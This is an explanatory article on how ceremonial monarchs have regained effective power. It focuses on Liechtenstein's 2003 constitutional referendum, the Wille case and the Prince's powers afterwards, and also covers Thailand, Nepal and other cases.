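# Ceremonial monarchs who regained power: Liechtenstein, Thailand, Nepal and other cases

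## What a ceremonial monarch is, and what counts as regaining power

A ceremonial monarch is a king, queen, emperor or prince who performs the acts of a head of state but does not decide them. The monarch opens parliament, receives ambassadors, signs laws and appoints the prime minister, but others have already decided what each act will be. Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast, in *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, count 42 monarchies among roughly 193 independent states. They class eight as absolute, and fifteen of the other thirty-four have the British king as monarch.

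Over the last two centuries, power has mostly moved from monarchs to ministers who answer to an elected parliament. In a few countries, including Liechtenstein, Thailand and Nepal, monarchs came to decide matters that they or their predecessors had only approved as a formality. They did so by different means, including a referendum, an understanding with generals and the suspension of a constitution. Ginsburg and colleagues regard moves back toward royal rule as rare, and know of few that lasted without large oil wealth.

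The usual name for the institution, "constitutional monarchy", is a poor guide to who holds power. Stepan, Linz and Minoves (2014), in *Democratic Parliamentary Monarchies*, use it for systems in which monarch and parliament need each other's support to form or end a government. If the elected parliament alone does this, they call the system a democratic parliamentary monarchy. Ginsburg and colleagues use "constitutional monarchy" for a monarchy whose titular ruler has no power at all. "Ceremonial" is the safer word for such a ruler, because a constitution can bind a monarch without making him a figurehead. In Imperial Germany, for example, the kaiser governed under a constitution, alongside a lower house that all adult men could elect, but he still appointed and dismissed the chancellor himself. Both groups of scholars agree that the first thing to check is who forms and ends governments.

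### How a monarch can hold wide powers and decide nothing

Formal power is what a constitution or statute entitles an office-holder to do. Effective power is the ability to change an outcome against the wishes of others who hold office or command force. In most European monarchies the two have diverged widely. Hazell and Morris (2020), in *How has Monarchy survived in the era of Modern Democracy?*, remark that a stranger who read the Danish constitution would conclude that the monarch runs the country. Norway's constitution still gives the king executive power and the choice of his own council, yet he has had no influence on the formation of governments since 1928, according to Anckar, in *Constitutional monarchies and semi-constitutional monarchies*. Sweden's 1809 constitution, which gave the king executive power, stayed in force until 1974, more than half a century after the king had lost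 any say over who governed. Sweden then rewrote the text to match the practice, which none of the other monarchies that Hazell and Morris compared has done.

Conventions, the unwritten rules on how formal powers are used, do much to keep formal power separate from effective power. The central convention is that the monarch acts on the advice of ministers, which the monarch must follow even though it is called advice. The sanction for breaking this rule is political. A monarch who refuses advice may lose the ministers who gave it, and must then find others who can carry a majority in parliament or face an election about the monarch's own conduct.

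A convention limits a monarch only to the extent that people agree on what it requires. Stepan and colleagues cite the historian Vernon Bogdanor's finding that in 1914 George V believed he could veto a bill and considered doing so over Irish Home Rule. Barber, in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, describes a stranger case, on which British constitutional lawyers still disagree, in which a prime minister advises the King to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed. The King would have to choose between obeying the prime minister and protecting Parliament. In Australia in 1975, the governor-general, who exercises the monarch's powers there, dismissed a prime minister whose budget the Senate had blocked. The written constitution plainly allowed this, but whether convention did remained in dispute, as Bulmer (2017) notes in *Constitutional Monarchs in Parliamentary Democracies*.

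Many constitutions also require countersignature, a minister's signature without which a monarch's act has no legal effect. In Belgium, a typical case, the minister who countersigns a royal order takes responsibility for it before parliament, so the king cannot carry out an idea of his own unless a minister agrees to answer for it. Spain applies the rule even to the appointment of the prime minister, which the president of the lower house countersigns. The Spanish king can act alone only in matters concerning the staff of his own household.

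Countersignature stops a monarch from acting alone, but it doesn't stop one from refusing to sign. Where a law needs the monarch's signature, only convention and fear of the consequences deter a refusal. After Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg refused in 2008 to sign a bill legalising euthanasia, for example, his office quickly lost the power to assent to laws.

The other restraint is money. According to Bulmer, the usual good practice is for all public revenue to go into the treasury and for the state to pay the monarch an allowance, known as the civil list. Parliament sets and audits the royal court's budget. Stepan and colleagues explain that money has historically restrained monarchs because a monarch who needs taxes has to bargain with the people who approve them. Every European monarchy had to levy taxes, but of the eight Arab monarchies, all except Jordan and Morocco can pay for soldiers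 and subsidies with oil revenue.

Scholars disagree about how much power this leaves the monarch. Hazell and Morris (2019), writing about Britain, hold that the monarch no longer has any effective discretion in appointing a prime minister, dissolving parliament or assenting to bills. The monarch retains only influence, through the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, which the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot listed. Hazell and Morris credit Queen Juliana of the Netherlands with using such influence to prevent the execution of war criminals. Barber goes further, arguing that a legal power shapes other people's behaviour even when nobody uses it, because they have to allow for the chance that the monarch will. The two views hardly differ in an ordinary year, but Barber's is more useful for studying recoveries, since a monarch can start using a dormant power again without any change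 in the law.

### The powers at stake

Seven powers recur in the history of monarchs who regained influence.

- Sanction of laws: the monarch's assent to a bill, so that refusing it is a veto.
- Appointing and dismissing governments: naming a prime minister or removing one, which leaves most room for choice when no party has a majority.
- Dissolving parliament: ending its term early and forcing an election, or refusing to do so when a prime minister asks.
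- Choosing judges: deciding who will rule on whether everybody else, the palace included, has kept within the law.
- Emergency decrees: orders with the force of law that the monarch issues without parliament, on the ground that a crisis leaves no time for it.
- Military command: an honorary title in most monarchies, and a real power where officers take their orders from the palace.
- Control of royal money: the right to own, manage and spend the assets of the crown without parliament's consent or audit.

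The scope of each power varies between countries. In Liechtenstein, for example, the power of sanction extends to the constitution. Article 112, as given in *Liechtenstein: Extracts of the Constitution*, requires the Prince's assent to an amendment even after parliament or the voters have approved it, except under the procedure for abolishing the monarchy. In his advice to constitution-writers, Bulmer is most wary of military command. He says that a royal court that controls the army, the diplomats and the security services is a private parallel government, and he recommends that all three report only to ministers.

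Even specialists find it hard to tell formal powers from effective ones. Anckar examined all twenty countries that were democracies with their own monarch at some point between 1800 and 2017, a total of 1,243 country-years. He relied mainly on V-Dem, a database in which experts on each country rate how politics works in practice. The experts credited so many monarchs with the power to appoint the prime minister, evidently including those who merely sign the appointment, that he left the item out of his later analysis. On the remaining measures, he still found seventeen countries in which a monarch had held some real power under democracy, at least for a while. He deliberately set a low threshold, and in Belgium and the Netherlands the power lasted only a year or so around a war or a colonial crisis.

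### A test for recovery

A recovery is a lasting or temporary rise in the effective power of an office that had been mostly ceremonial. A case must meet three conditions to count as a recovery.

1. The office was mostly ceremonial beforehand. People other than the monarch settled who governed, what became law and what the army did.
2. The monarch's effective power then rose. A grander constitutional text is not enough.
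3. The monarch used the power against resistance, and so changed an outcome that others with office or force wanted to keep.

The test requires resistance because, without it, any monarch who happened to agree with the government would pass. In Monaco, for example, the Prince on paper dominates the executive, has an absolute veto and can dissolve the legislature at will. Anckar found it difficult to compare these written powers with practice because parties loyal to the Prince have always dominated parliament, so there have been few conflicts. Their agreement alone doesn't show which side would have given way in a dispute.

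Threatening to use a power counts as using it. If ministers drop a bill because they expect a veto, the monarch has changed the outcome without leaving a refusal on the record. This makes the test harder to apply and biases it toward monarchs who quarrel in public, because a king who works through friends in the army and the courts will leave less evidence than one who goes on television. A recovery of power counts even if it was illegal or collapsed within a few years.

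Being "mostly ceremonial" is a matter of degree, and Liechtenstein is hard to classify. Anckar places it among the very small states whose monarchs have been powerful for many decades, which suggests that the 2003 referendum confirmed the prince's long-standing power more than it restored lost power. Whether Liechtenstein fully meets the definition depends on how far earlier princes had let their powers lapse.

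### What resembles a recovery and is not one

Most monarchs who hold power in democracies never gave it up. In almost all the countries Anckar studied, the monarch's powers carried over directly from before democracy. King Alexander I of Yugoslavia, for example, received extensive powers under the constitution of 1921, enlarged them, and in 1929 abolished the constitution and ruled alone. His power rose, and he used it against resistance, but he had never been a figurehead, so we can learn little from cases like his about how a ceremonial monarch regains power.

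A single intervention in a crisis can closely resemble regaining power. When army officers and Civil Guards tried to overthrow Spain's government in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform, ordered the troops back to barracks and spoke to key generals one by one. He had effective power that night, but afterwards he went back to signing what ministers sent him. Ginsburg and colleagues call this service "crisis insurance" and use a model to explain why it need not increase the monarch's powers.

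In the model, two parties divide a prize worth 1. A party that fights can expect *p* − *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is what it loses by fighting. In a crisis, each side misjudges the other's strength, and at least one prefers to fight. A monarch with no power of his own may, with probability *q*, find a new division that gives this party *S*. The party gives up *R* to maintain the monarchy. Once a crisis has come, the party is better off with a monarch if *q* × (*S* − *p* + *c*), the chance of a settlement times the gain from settling instead of fighting, is greater than *R*. The monarch's power stays at zero throughout. He is useful because he gives both sides a division they can agree on, and either side could discard him the next day.

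A monarch can also lose his remaining power by intervening. In 1920 Christian X of Denmark dismissed a prime minister who would not claim Central Schleswig, a territory whose people had voted to stay with Germany. He had the formal power to do this, but crowds protested, the unions called a general strike, and he eventually accepted parliament as the final authority. Stepan and colleagues write that no Danish monarch has since dared to challenge a prime minister with a majority. Repetition therefore distinguishes recovering power from intervening. Once politicians and generals expect the monarch to arbitrate the next crisis too, and adjust their plans accordingly, the office has gained power that lasts between crises.

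Finally, a restoration can raise the standing of the throne while leaving decisions to others, as it did in Japan, Greece and Cambodia. In 1868, Japanese reformers gathered around the emperor and ended centuries of government by the shoguns, who were hereditary military rulers. The constitution that followed had the emperor choose the ministers, but according to Ginsburg and colleagues he had little influence in practice. In Greece, General Georgios Kondylis brought the king back in 1935 through a referendum that was probably rigged. Anckar thinks Kondylis wanted a king mainly to make his own rule look legitimate. Cambodia restored its monarchy in 1993, but the prime minister in effect chooses the king.

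The table below omits Japan for that reason, although it is the best-known "restoration". Thailand has three entries because its palace used different means at different times. Liechtenstein is included, with the reservation already made, because its Prince obtained the new constitution by an open vote. According to the Princely House of Liechtenstein's *The Liechtenstein Constitution*, 64.3 percent of voters approved his proposal. The dates for Nepal cover a gradual takeover, from the postponed elections of 2002 to direct rule in 2005.

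| Route | Case | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote | Liechtenstein, 2003 | Continuing |
| Alliance with an army | Thailand under King Bhumibol, up to 1973 | Passed into the arbiter's role |
| Arbitration | Thailand under King Bhumibol, from 1973 | Until his death in 2016, with interruptions |
| Arbitration | Malaysia, 2020 | From one crisis to the next |
| Statute and decree | Thailand under King Vajiralongkorn, from 2016 | Continuing |
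| Emergency rule | Nepal, 2002 to 2005 | Collapsed; a republic by 2008 |
| Coup | Sweden, 1772 | Until 1809 |
| Coup | Bulgaria, 1935 | Until the king's death in 1943 |
| Coup | Iran, 1953 | Until the Shah left in January 1979 |

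## How the Prince of Liechtenstein won the 2003 referendum

Liechtenstein is a principality of about 38,000 people between Switzerland and Austria. In March 2003 its voters approved constitutional changes that Prince Hans-Adam II had drafted. The vote ended a quarrel between him and elected politicians that had begun in 1992. The Prince had told voters that his family would withdraw if he lost.

### Whether the Prince was ever ceremonial

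The 1921 constitution grew out of negotiations in which the Christian-Social People's Party won concessions from the envoys of Prince Johann II. The party's successor, the Vaterländische Union, calls these "castle agreements" an essential basis of the constitution. The constitution placed state power jointly in the Prince and the people, an arrangement that constitutional theorists call dualism, according to Merki's *Liechtensteins Verfassung 1992–2003*, a collection of documents on the later dispute. A law needed both the approval of the parliament, the Landtag (which now has 25 members), and the sanction of the Prince. The constitution was much less clear about who should prevail when the two disagreed.

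For decades this hardly mattered. Until 1938 the princes lived mainly in Vienna and seldom visited. Franz Josef II, a popular and cautious prince who reigned from 1938 to 1989, was the first to live entirely in the country. The political scientist Wilfried Marxer writes that the princes' restraint let people hold the "illusion" that Liechtenstein was a parliamentary monarchy, in which the people's representatives governed and the Prince stood for the nation.

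The idea that the Prince was only ceremonial seems to have been an illusion. In 1965, during the quiet period, a Landtag committee, the Landtag, the government and the Prince all read the constitution as requiring a government to have the confidence of both Landtag and Prince. This account comes from the Liechtenstein government's *Initiativbegehren auf Abänderung der Landesverfassung*, the official brochure for the 2003 vote, in which the government argued for the Prince's side. If this account is accurate, politicians accepted even in 1965 that a prince could bring a government down.

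Liechtenstein therefore fits the definition of a recovery only loosely, and the case is better described as a prince defending and extending a dormant power. Franz Josef II often behaved like a ceremonial monarch, but no convention obliged his son to do the same. Wolf (2015), in *Different Approaches, Different Results in Small State Studies*, calls this habit "princely self-restraint" and argues that the country's real political system depends heavily on the reigning Prince's personality.

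### The clash of October 1992

Hans-Adam took over most of his father's powers in 1984 and succeeded him in 1989. In 1992 he fell out with the government over when Liechtenstein should vote on joining the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the European Union's single market to some countries outside the Union. Switzerland, with which Liechtenstein had a customs union, was due to vote on the same question on 6 December. The government and the Landtag wanted to wait for the Swiss result, but the Prince insisted on voting first because he wanted a foreign policy less dependent on Switzerland.

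On 28 October the Prince threatened to dissolve the Landtag and dismiss the prime minister, Hans Brunhart. About 2,000 people demonstrated outside the government building in Vaduz, the capital. Even ten years later, the country had fewer than 17,000 registered voters. Alber, in *EWR-Beitritt als Jahrhundertentscheid*, recalls that the quarrel brought Liechtenstein to the edge of a state crisis. The two sides settled the same day. They agreed that Liechtenstein would vote on joining the European Economic Area (EEA) after Switzerland did, as the government wished, but would stay committed to the EEA even if the Swiss refused, as the Prince wished. The Swiss voted against joining, but Liechtenstein's voters approved membership with 55.8 percent in favor, and the country joined in 1995.

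The Prince got most of what he wanted by conceding the date. He backed down from dismissing anyone once the government, the Landtag and a large crowd united against him. He did not face such united opposition again in the next ten years.

### The Wille case

The 1992 dispute left open who should decide when the Prince and the Landtag read the constitution differently. Under Article 112 at the time (the present Article 112 covers amendments), the Constitutional Court decided disagreements about the constitution's meaning that "the Government" and the Landtag could not resolve. Herbert Wille, the deputy prime minister, held that "the Government" included the Prince, which meant the court could rule against the Prince. Under the Prince's own reading, no court had that power.

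The government had included Wille's interpretation in its comments on a bill to reform the court. The Landtag passed the bill on 11 November 1992, two weeks after the clash, but the Prince did not sign it, so it never became law. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Wille v. Liechtenstein* (1999) records these events and what happened to Wille.

Wille left the government in 1993, and that December the Prince appointed him president of the Administrative Court, which hears appeals against government decisions. On 16 February 1995 Wille gave a public lecture at the Liechtenstein-Institut, a research institute, and repeated his view of Article 112. After reading about the lecture in a newspaper, the Prince wrote to Wille that Wille's attitude to the constitution made him unfit for public office and that he would not appoint him to public office again, whoever proposed him. The Prince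 also claimed that in 1992 Wille had said, in effect, that he did not feel bound by parts of the constitution. Wille denied saying this.

The Landtag discussed the letter behind closed doors and concluded unanimously that the lecture gave no reason to question Wille's position. When his term ended in 1997, the Landtag proposed him for another. Three days later the Prince refused, adding that the Landtag could elect Wille an associate judge if it did not share the Prince's doubts.

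In Strasbourg the government argued that the Prince's letter was private and that nobody has a right to a public post. The court accepted that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to enter the civil service, but it found that the letter was a reprimand for an opinion and was likely to discourage Wille from voicing it again. The Prince had written in the middle of Wille's term, when there was no vacancy to fill. The judges added that the opinion was not outlandish, since the government had held a similar view in 1991 and a majority of the Landtag had agreed. No one had pointed to a fault in Wille's work as a judge.

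The court found, by sixteen votes to one, a breach of Wille's freedom of expression. It also found, by the same majority, that he had no effective remedy in Liechtenstein, because the government could not name any complaint against the Prince that the Constitutional Court had accepted since it was set up in 1925. Judge Cabral Barreto dissented because he thought that the letter only announced an intention, and that the refusal of 1997 concerned access to public office, which the Convention does not cover.

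Liechtenstein had to pay Wille 10,000 Swiss francs for distress and about 91,000 for costs. The court did not order the state to reinstate him, and he became a researcher at the institute where he had lectured. His case is the best evidence from before 2003 of the Prince's effective power, because the Landtag wanted Wille on the bench and the Prince kept him off it. The Prince kept this power despite losing the lawsuit, though the ruling embarrassed him. In April 2000 the Prince told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the monarchy was "in a difficult situation".

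### Failed talks and rival initiatives

Negotiations over a new constitutional text began in 1993. By the Prince's account, prominent figures had declared the 1921 constitution out of date at the end of 1992, and he offered talks when he opened the Landtag the following spring. The Landtag voted 23 to 2 to set up a commission that would work out a reform with him. After several years, the Prince, the government, and majorities of both the commission and the Landtag supported a draft. But it fell short of the three-quarters majority in the Landtag needed for an amendment, which was 19 votes if all 25 members took part.

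In an interview with the journalist Stefan Batliner (2013), Marxer recalled that the Prince's proposals met resistance in the Landtag for a long time. They gained support when the Progressive Citizens' Party, one of the two large parties, backed them after several rounds of talks and changes to the draft. The party had won 13 of the 25 seats in 2001 and was governing alone.

On 2 August 2002 the Prince and his son Alois registered their proposal as a popular initiative, a procedure that lets citizens force a vote by collecting 1,500 signatures. Opponents found it odd for a head of state to use it. In *Memorandum zur Frage der Vereinbarkeit des Entwurfes zur Abänderung der Verfassung*, Batliner, Kley and Wille (2002) put "popular initiative" in quotation marks and examined whether the draft met European standards. Gerard Batliner was a former prime minister, and Andreas Kley had represented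 Wille in the Strasbourg case, which the paper in a sense continued.

In October 2002 a citizens' committee registered a rival initiative called *Verfassungsfrieden*, or "constitutional peace". Under its main provision, if the Prince refused a law that the Landtag had passed, voters could decide on it, and a law they approved would not need his sanction. The rival draft would also have bound the Prince to the Constitutional Court's rulings on what the constitution meant. The Prince's draft instead repealed the old Article 112. The government insisted that the court would keep broad powers under another article, including the power to strike down laws that the Prince had signed. Opponents replied that no one would be left to settle disputes between the Prince and the Landtag, so the stronger side would win.

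On 18 December 2002 the Landtag voted on both drafts. The Prince's draft received 13 votes, matching the number of seats his allies held, and the rival draft received 6. Both therefore went to the voters.

### The vote

The campaign was the fiercest Marxer could remember for any vote in Liechtenstein. According to The Independent's *Liechtenstein voters make prince Europe's most powerful ruler*, opponents of the Prince found animal remains on their doorsteps, including a disembowelled cat. The Prince accused his critics of seeking help abroad. The Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, had criticised his draft, and he complained that it wanted to dictate Liechtenstein's constitution.

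Voters answered three questions on one ballot paper: whether they accepted the Prince's draft, whether they accepted the rival draft, and which they preferred if both passed. Liechtenstein had introduced this method in 1987 but had never used it. Voting ended on 16 March 2003, and 87.67 percent of the 16,932 registered voters took part.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Share in favour | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
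| The Prince's initiative | 9,412 | 5,221 | 64.32% | 35.68% |
| "Constitutional peace" | 2,394 | 12,065 | 16.56% | 83.44% |

More than half of all registered voters backed the Prince's draft. His opponents were divided, and at least 2,827 of the 5,221 people who rejected his draft did not vote for the rival one either. Some of them presumably wanted to keep the 1921 constitution as it was, and the opposition groups had told people who wanted this to vote no twice. The split did not decide the result, though, because even a united opposition would have had little more than a third of the vote.

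### The threat to leave

In a letter that the government printed in its brochure, the Prince and Alois wrote that the princely house would withdraw from the dispute if voters rejected the reform. They warned that the country would then, at best, return to its situation before 1938, when the reigning prince and his family lived abroad, and that a no vote might well be "the beginning of the end" of the principality. The family's obvious destination was Vienna, where it had a seat.

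The Prince's threat to leave could sway even voters who doubted it, as long as they cared a great deal whether he stayed. In a simple model, a voter dislikes the reform by an amount *D*, values the Prince's presence at *V*, and thinks he will leave with probability *q* if he loses. She votes yes if *q* × *V* is greater than *D*. If she values his presence five times as much as she dislikes the reform, a one-in-four chance of his leaving is enough for her to vote yes.

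They evidently did care, though it is less obvious what they would have lost. Marxer thinks that the Prince's actual address mattered little, but that the announcement had enormous symbolic force because most people in Liechtenstein want Prince and people to be close. Voters probably also feared for their prosperity. During the reign of the first resident prince, Liechtenstein had gone from a poor farming country to one of the richest in the world. A voter could doubt that the Prince had caused this and still not want to risk being wrong. Opponents appealed to the same fear, warning that a yes vote would isolate Liechtenstein in Europe and endanger its prosperity.

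The Prince's threat to leave was credible mainly because he had little to lose by going. His family had ruled from Vienna for most of its history, and he was rich in his own right. Jacobin's *Liechtenstein’s Feudal Prince Has Become a Libertarian Hero* (2025), a hostile portrait, calls him Europe's richest monarch. His record of carrying out threats was more mixed. In 1992 he threatened to dismiss a government but settled within the day. In 1995 he said he would never reappoint Wille, and two years later he kept his word. Many opponents doubted that he would leave, and Marxer said ten years later that he could not judge.

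If Hans-Adam had moved to Vienna as he threatened, he would still have been prince and kept his powers under the 1921 constitution, including the veto. He even argued in his letter that the old constitution gave him more rights than the reform would. If so, it is puzzling that he threatened to leave unless voters reduced them. He most likely wanted certainty, since he had told the Los Angeles Times that the constitution was ambiguous about disagreements between him and parliament or the people. The reform reduced some of his formal powers, but it settled in his favour most of what politicians had been disputing since 1992.

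Whether voters chose freely under this threat depends partly on what the Prince owed them. If his presence was a favour, his letter was fair warning that he might move to Vienna, as any private person may. His opponents pointed out that a head of state has constitutional duties. On that view, he was threatening to neglect his office unless he got better terms for holding it.

The opponents' argument about the veto is stronger than their argument about residence. They complained that when citizens recently filed a popular initiative, the Prince announced that he would refuse to sanction it even if voters approved it. Under the existing constitution, he could also block the rival draft, the "constitutional peace". It was on the ballot paper, but it could not take effect without his consent. Voters could therefore accept his terms or keep the old constitution with an aggrieved and perhaps absent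 Prince.

So the result is strong evidence that most voters wanted to keep the Prince, but weak evidence that they wanted his amendments. Marxer also thinks the campaign turned a vote on constitutional clauses into a vote of confidence in the princely house, that the clauses had no decisive influence, and that most people had decided long before. He was not a neutral observer, since Maier (2003), in *Das Primat der Demokratie über die Monarchie ist in Europa Standard*, reported that he spoke at an event of the rival committee and argued that democratic procedures need not produce democratic content. But the Liechtenstein-Institut's *Political communication and referendum. A case study on constitutional reform in Liechtenstein* also found that campaigners' framing of the proposal strongly influenced how people formed their opinions.

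Veenendaal (2017), in *The curious case of Liechtenstein*, asks whether a country is still a democracy if its citizens voluntarily give important powers to an unelected ruler. For the 2003 referendum, the answer depends largely on what counts as voluntary. Nobody forced voters to say yes, but the prince, who stood to gain from the result, had threatened to leave the country if they said no.

### Why the voters agreed

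*Party politics in the Principality of Liechtenstein* (Veenendaal, 2022) provides the most useful evidence on the wider causes. Veenendaal spent two weeks in the country in January 2014 and interviewed fourteen people, including the Prince, the prime minister, members of all four parties in the Landtag, journalists and academics. He checked their accounts against documents and earlier studies. The interviews are better evidence of how the political elite saw the monarchy in 2014 than of why 9,412 people voted yes in 2003.

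The Prince was wealthy enough to leave and, unlike most monarchs, did not depend on parliament for money, but this does not explain why voters wanted him to stay.

Small size is a more plausible explanation. Veenendaal cites several studies finding that small states are especially likely to be monarchies, and notes that the two most powerful monarchs in Europe reign in Liechtenstein and Monaco. In a very small country, the ruling family can also seem part of what makes it a country. Liechtenstein is named after its dynasty, and the Prince's letter presented the vote as a defence of a small sovereign state against foreign critics. But San Marino is about as small and is a republic, so small size can at most make a strong monarchy easier to sustain.

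Distrust of parties is harder to find in the record. The two large parties took 91.2 percent of the vote in 2001. Veenendaal found that they barely differed, since both are conservative and monarchist. The Free List, the one party that openly criticised the Prince's political role, won 8.8 percent and a single seat. Four times that share voted against the Prince's draft in 2003, so many supporters of the monarchist parties must have rejected it. These voters had no large party that consistently represented their views on the monarchy.

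Direct democracy was the most important procedural factor in the Prince's victory. Without it, the reform would have failed in December 2002, because the Prince had only 13 of the 19 votes he needed in the Landtag. A popular initiative needed only a simple majority of voters.

In his book *The State in the Third Millennium* (2009), Hans-Adam makes direct democracy central to the monarchy's claim to rule. In Veenendaal's summary, he argues that Liechtenstein is the only country that combines monarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy, and that the people's new right to abolish the monarchy gives it democratic legitimacy. *This is how Liechtenstein invented the corporate state out of nothing*, from the advocacy site SwissFederalism, quotes his wider theory that the state should be a service company that has to compete for customers, with even single municipalities free to secede.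 The theory explains his willingness to let voters dismiss him, but it explains the vote less convincingly. He published it six years after the referendum, and if Marxer is right that the individual clauses hardly affected the result, the right to abolish the monarchy cannot have won over many voters.

Liechtenstein was just as small under Franz Josef II, its large parties were just as alike, and its people could already vote on laws, so these conditions do not explain the timing. Since then, the throne had passed to a man willing to use its powers, and the 2001 election had given a majority to a party willing to work with him. That party's government could present the Prince's draft as a compromise, which Marxer thinks helped him greatly, and it used the official brochure to advise voters to say yes.

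## The Prince of Liechtenstein's powers since 2003 and their use

The amendments of March 2003 mainly changed who prevails when the Prince and the Landtag disagree. They gave the Prince fewer new powers than some reports suggested. The 1921 constitution already required his sanction for every law, although RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, listed a veto over legislation among his gains.

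The table compares five powers, based on the Princely House's draft, *Verfassungsvorschlag für das Fürstentum Liechtenstein* (2002), which gives the old and new wording with a commentary.

| Power | Before 2003 | Since 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction of laws | The Prince could block the Landtag and the voters, with no deadline | The same, but six months' silence counts as refusal |
| Dismissing the government | Disputed whether the Prince could act alone | The Prince or the Landtag can act alone |
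| Emergency decrees | The Landtag could not block them, and they had no fixed limits | The Landtag still cannot block them, but they lapse after six months |
| Choosing judges | The Landtag elected some alone; the Prince could refuse others | The Prince can block a recommendation, but the Landtag can turn to the voters |
| Disputes about the constitution's meaning | The Constitutional Court decided, though perhaps not against the Prince | The Prince and a large Landtag majority must agree |

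### How the amendments changed each power

Neither the Landtag nor the voters can override the Prince's veto on an ordinary law. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Old Monarchies in Old Europe. Anything new?* (2021) contrasts this with Sweden, where the king signs no laws. The new part of Article 65 sets a deadline, after which an unsigned bill counts as refused. Previously, a bill could remain unsigned indefinitely, as the 1992 bill to reform the Constitutional Court did. Such cases make vetoes hard to count. Marxer's *Monarchy and Direct Democracy in Liechtenstein* (2021) gives a hunting law of 1961 as the only refusal of sanction up to then, but the unsigned 1992 bill also failed.

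The change to Article 80, on dismissing the government, was larger. Under the old wording, the Landtag could ask the Prince to remove a minister it no longer trusted. Peter Bussjäger, Liechtenstein's member of the Venice Commission, writes in the Commission's *Thirty-Year Quest for Democracy through Law* (2020) that the Prince and the Landtag had to agree to dismiss a government. In the politicians' 1965 reading, the Prince could have dismissed it alone.

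The new Article 80 makes clear that a government loses its authority as soon as either the Prince or the Landtag withdraws confidence. The Prince then appoints an interim government without needing the Landtag's approval. The interim government must face a confidence vote in the Landtag within four months, unless the Prince has already appointed a regular government on the Landtag's proposal. He can therefore remove a government that the Landtag supports, but he needs the Landtag to install a lasting one. Article 80 does not expressly stop him from appointing another interim government if the first loses its vote. The Landtag also gained power, since it can now remove a whole government without the Prince's agreement. Removing a single minister requires both to agree, so either can block the removal.

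The 2003 revision narrowed the Prince's power to issue emergency decrees. The old Article 10 allowed him to do whatever the state's security and welfare required in urgent cases. He still may, but a decree can now only restrict how parts of the constitution apply, and cannot repeal them. According to the English text published by the Constitute Project, a database of constitutions, no decree may limit the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or the rule against punishment without law. Decrees also may not restrict the articles on the succession, on no confidence in the Prince and on abolishing the monarchy.

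The head of government must countersign a decree, but the Prince may have just chosen that person himself under Article 80, which weakens the check. According to the commentary on the draft, the Prince may take urgent measures alone if no member of the government can act.

The Prince gained control over which candidates for judge the Landtag considers, but lost the final say on appointments. Before 2003, the Landtag elected the members of the Constitutional Court and needed his confirmation only for its choice of president. It also elected four judges of the Administrative Court, while the Prince appointed that court's president and deputy president on its proposal. A joint commission now looks for candidates for every court. Its members are one representative from each party in the Landtag, up to the same number appointed by the Prince, and the justice minister. The Prince chairs the commission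 and has a casting vote, but this adds little to his power because no candidate can go to the Landtag without his consent.

If the Landtag rejects the commission's candidate for judge and the two sides cannot agree on another within four weeks, the Landtag must nominate its own candidate and call a popular vote. Citizens can also nominate candidates, and the Prince must appoint the winner. In 1997 the Prince could refuse to appoint Herbert Wille as a judge whatever the Landtag thought, but under the present rules the Landtag could ask voters to elect Wille.

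Wille and the Prince first quarrelled over whether the Constitutional Court could settle a dispute between the Prince and the Landtag about what the constitution meant. Under the new Article 112, a generally binding interpretation needs the same approval as an amendment. All members of the Landtag present must support it, or three-quarters of them at two successive sittings, and the Prince must then consent. Either side can therefore block an interpretation, and if neither gives way, the dispute stays open. This favours the Prince, because he can dismiss a government or leave a law unsigned on his own, while the Landtag cannot make a law without him.

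### What citizens received in exchange

The Prince also stopped appointing civil servants, but his main offer to voters was a set of rights they could use against him. Under Article 13ter, they can declare no confidence in him through a five-step procedure.

1. At least 1,500 citizens submit a motion of no confidence and give their reasons.
2. The Landtag makes a recommendation at its next sitting and orders a popular vote.
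3. The voters accept or reject the motion.
4. If they accept it, the motion goes to the Prince, and the Princely House decides what to do under its own house law.
5. The Prince informs the Landtag of the decision within six months.

The Princely House makes its decision at step four, and the popular vote does not bind it. According to the commentary, the family council, to which the Prince does not belong, may warn him, but may depose him only if he has ignored a warning or if his misconduct was so serious that a warning would plainly be inadequate. The council has to judge whether he has harmed the reputation, honour or welfare of the House or the country. A Prince could lose the confidence of most voters over a veto without his relatives finding that he had done such harm. The Landtag cannot change the test, because the House makes its own law, which no constitutional amendment can alter.

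The right of secession also depends on the consent of others, including the Prince. Any of the eleven municipalities may begin leaving the principality if a majority of the citizens living there vote to do so. A law or a treaty must then set the terms, and the commentary notes that either would need the consent of the Prince, the Landtag and possibly the voters of the whole country. If there is a treaty, the municipality votes again once negotiations are over.

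Article 113, on abolishing the monarchy, goes further than the other two rights because the Prince has no veto. Again, 1,500 citizens can start the procedure. If the voters approve, the Landtag drafts a republican constitution by a simple majority of its members and puts it to a popular vote one to two years later. The Prince may submit his own new constitution for the same vote. If he does not, the republican draft needs only an absolute majority.

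If the Prince submits his own draft, voters choose among the republic, that draft and the existing constitution. Each voter has two votes, one for each option he or she wants in a runoff fourteen days later. This rule could work against a republican majority. If 60 of every 100 voters want a republic, the other 40 vote for the two monarchical constitutions, and the republicans divide their second votes evenly, each monarchical constitution receives 40 + 30 = 70 votes. The republic receives 60 and misses the runoff, although most voters want it. With votes divided this way, it would need more than two-thirds support to be sure of reaching the runoff. Republicans could avoid this by all giving their second vote to the same monarchical option, which would take some discipline.

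According to Marxer, nobody had used any of these new rights by December 2021.

### The Venice Commission's objections

Opponents of the draft had complained to the Council of Europe in September 2002, and the Bureau of its Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission for advice. The commission adopted its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution of Liechtenstein* (2002) at its session of 13 and 14 December, three months before the referendum.

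In the passages that Bussjäger quotes, the commission mainly objected that nobody would answer for the Prince's acts. In the monarchies it used for comparison, the monarch is immune from the courts because a minister countersigns each act and answers for it. The draft kept the immunity but allowed the Prince to dismiss a government or let a bill lapse on his own judgment. It also excluded his functions from the Landtag's oversight. The commission called the rule on dismissing governments "in flat contradiction with the principle of representation".

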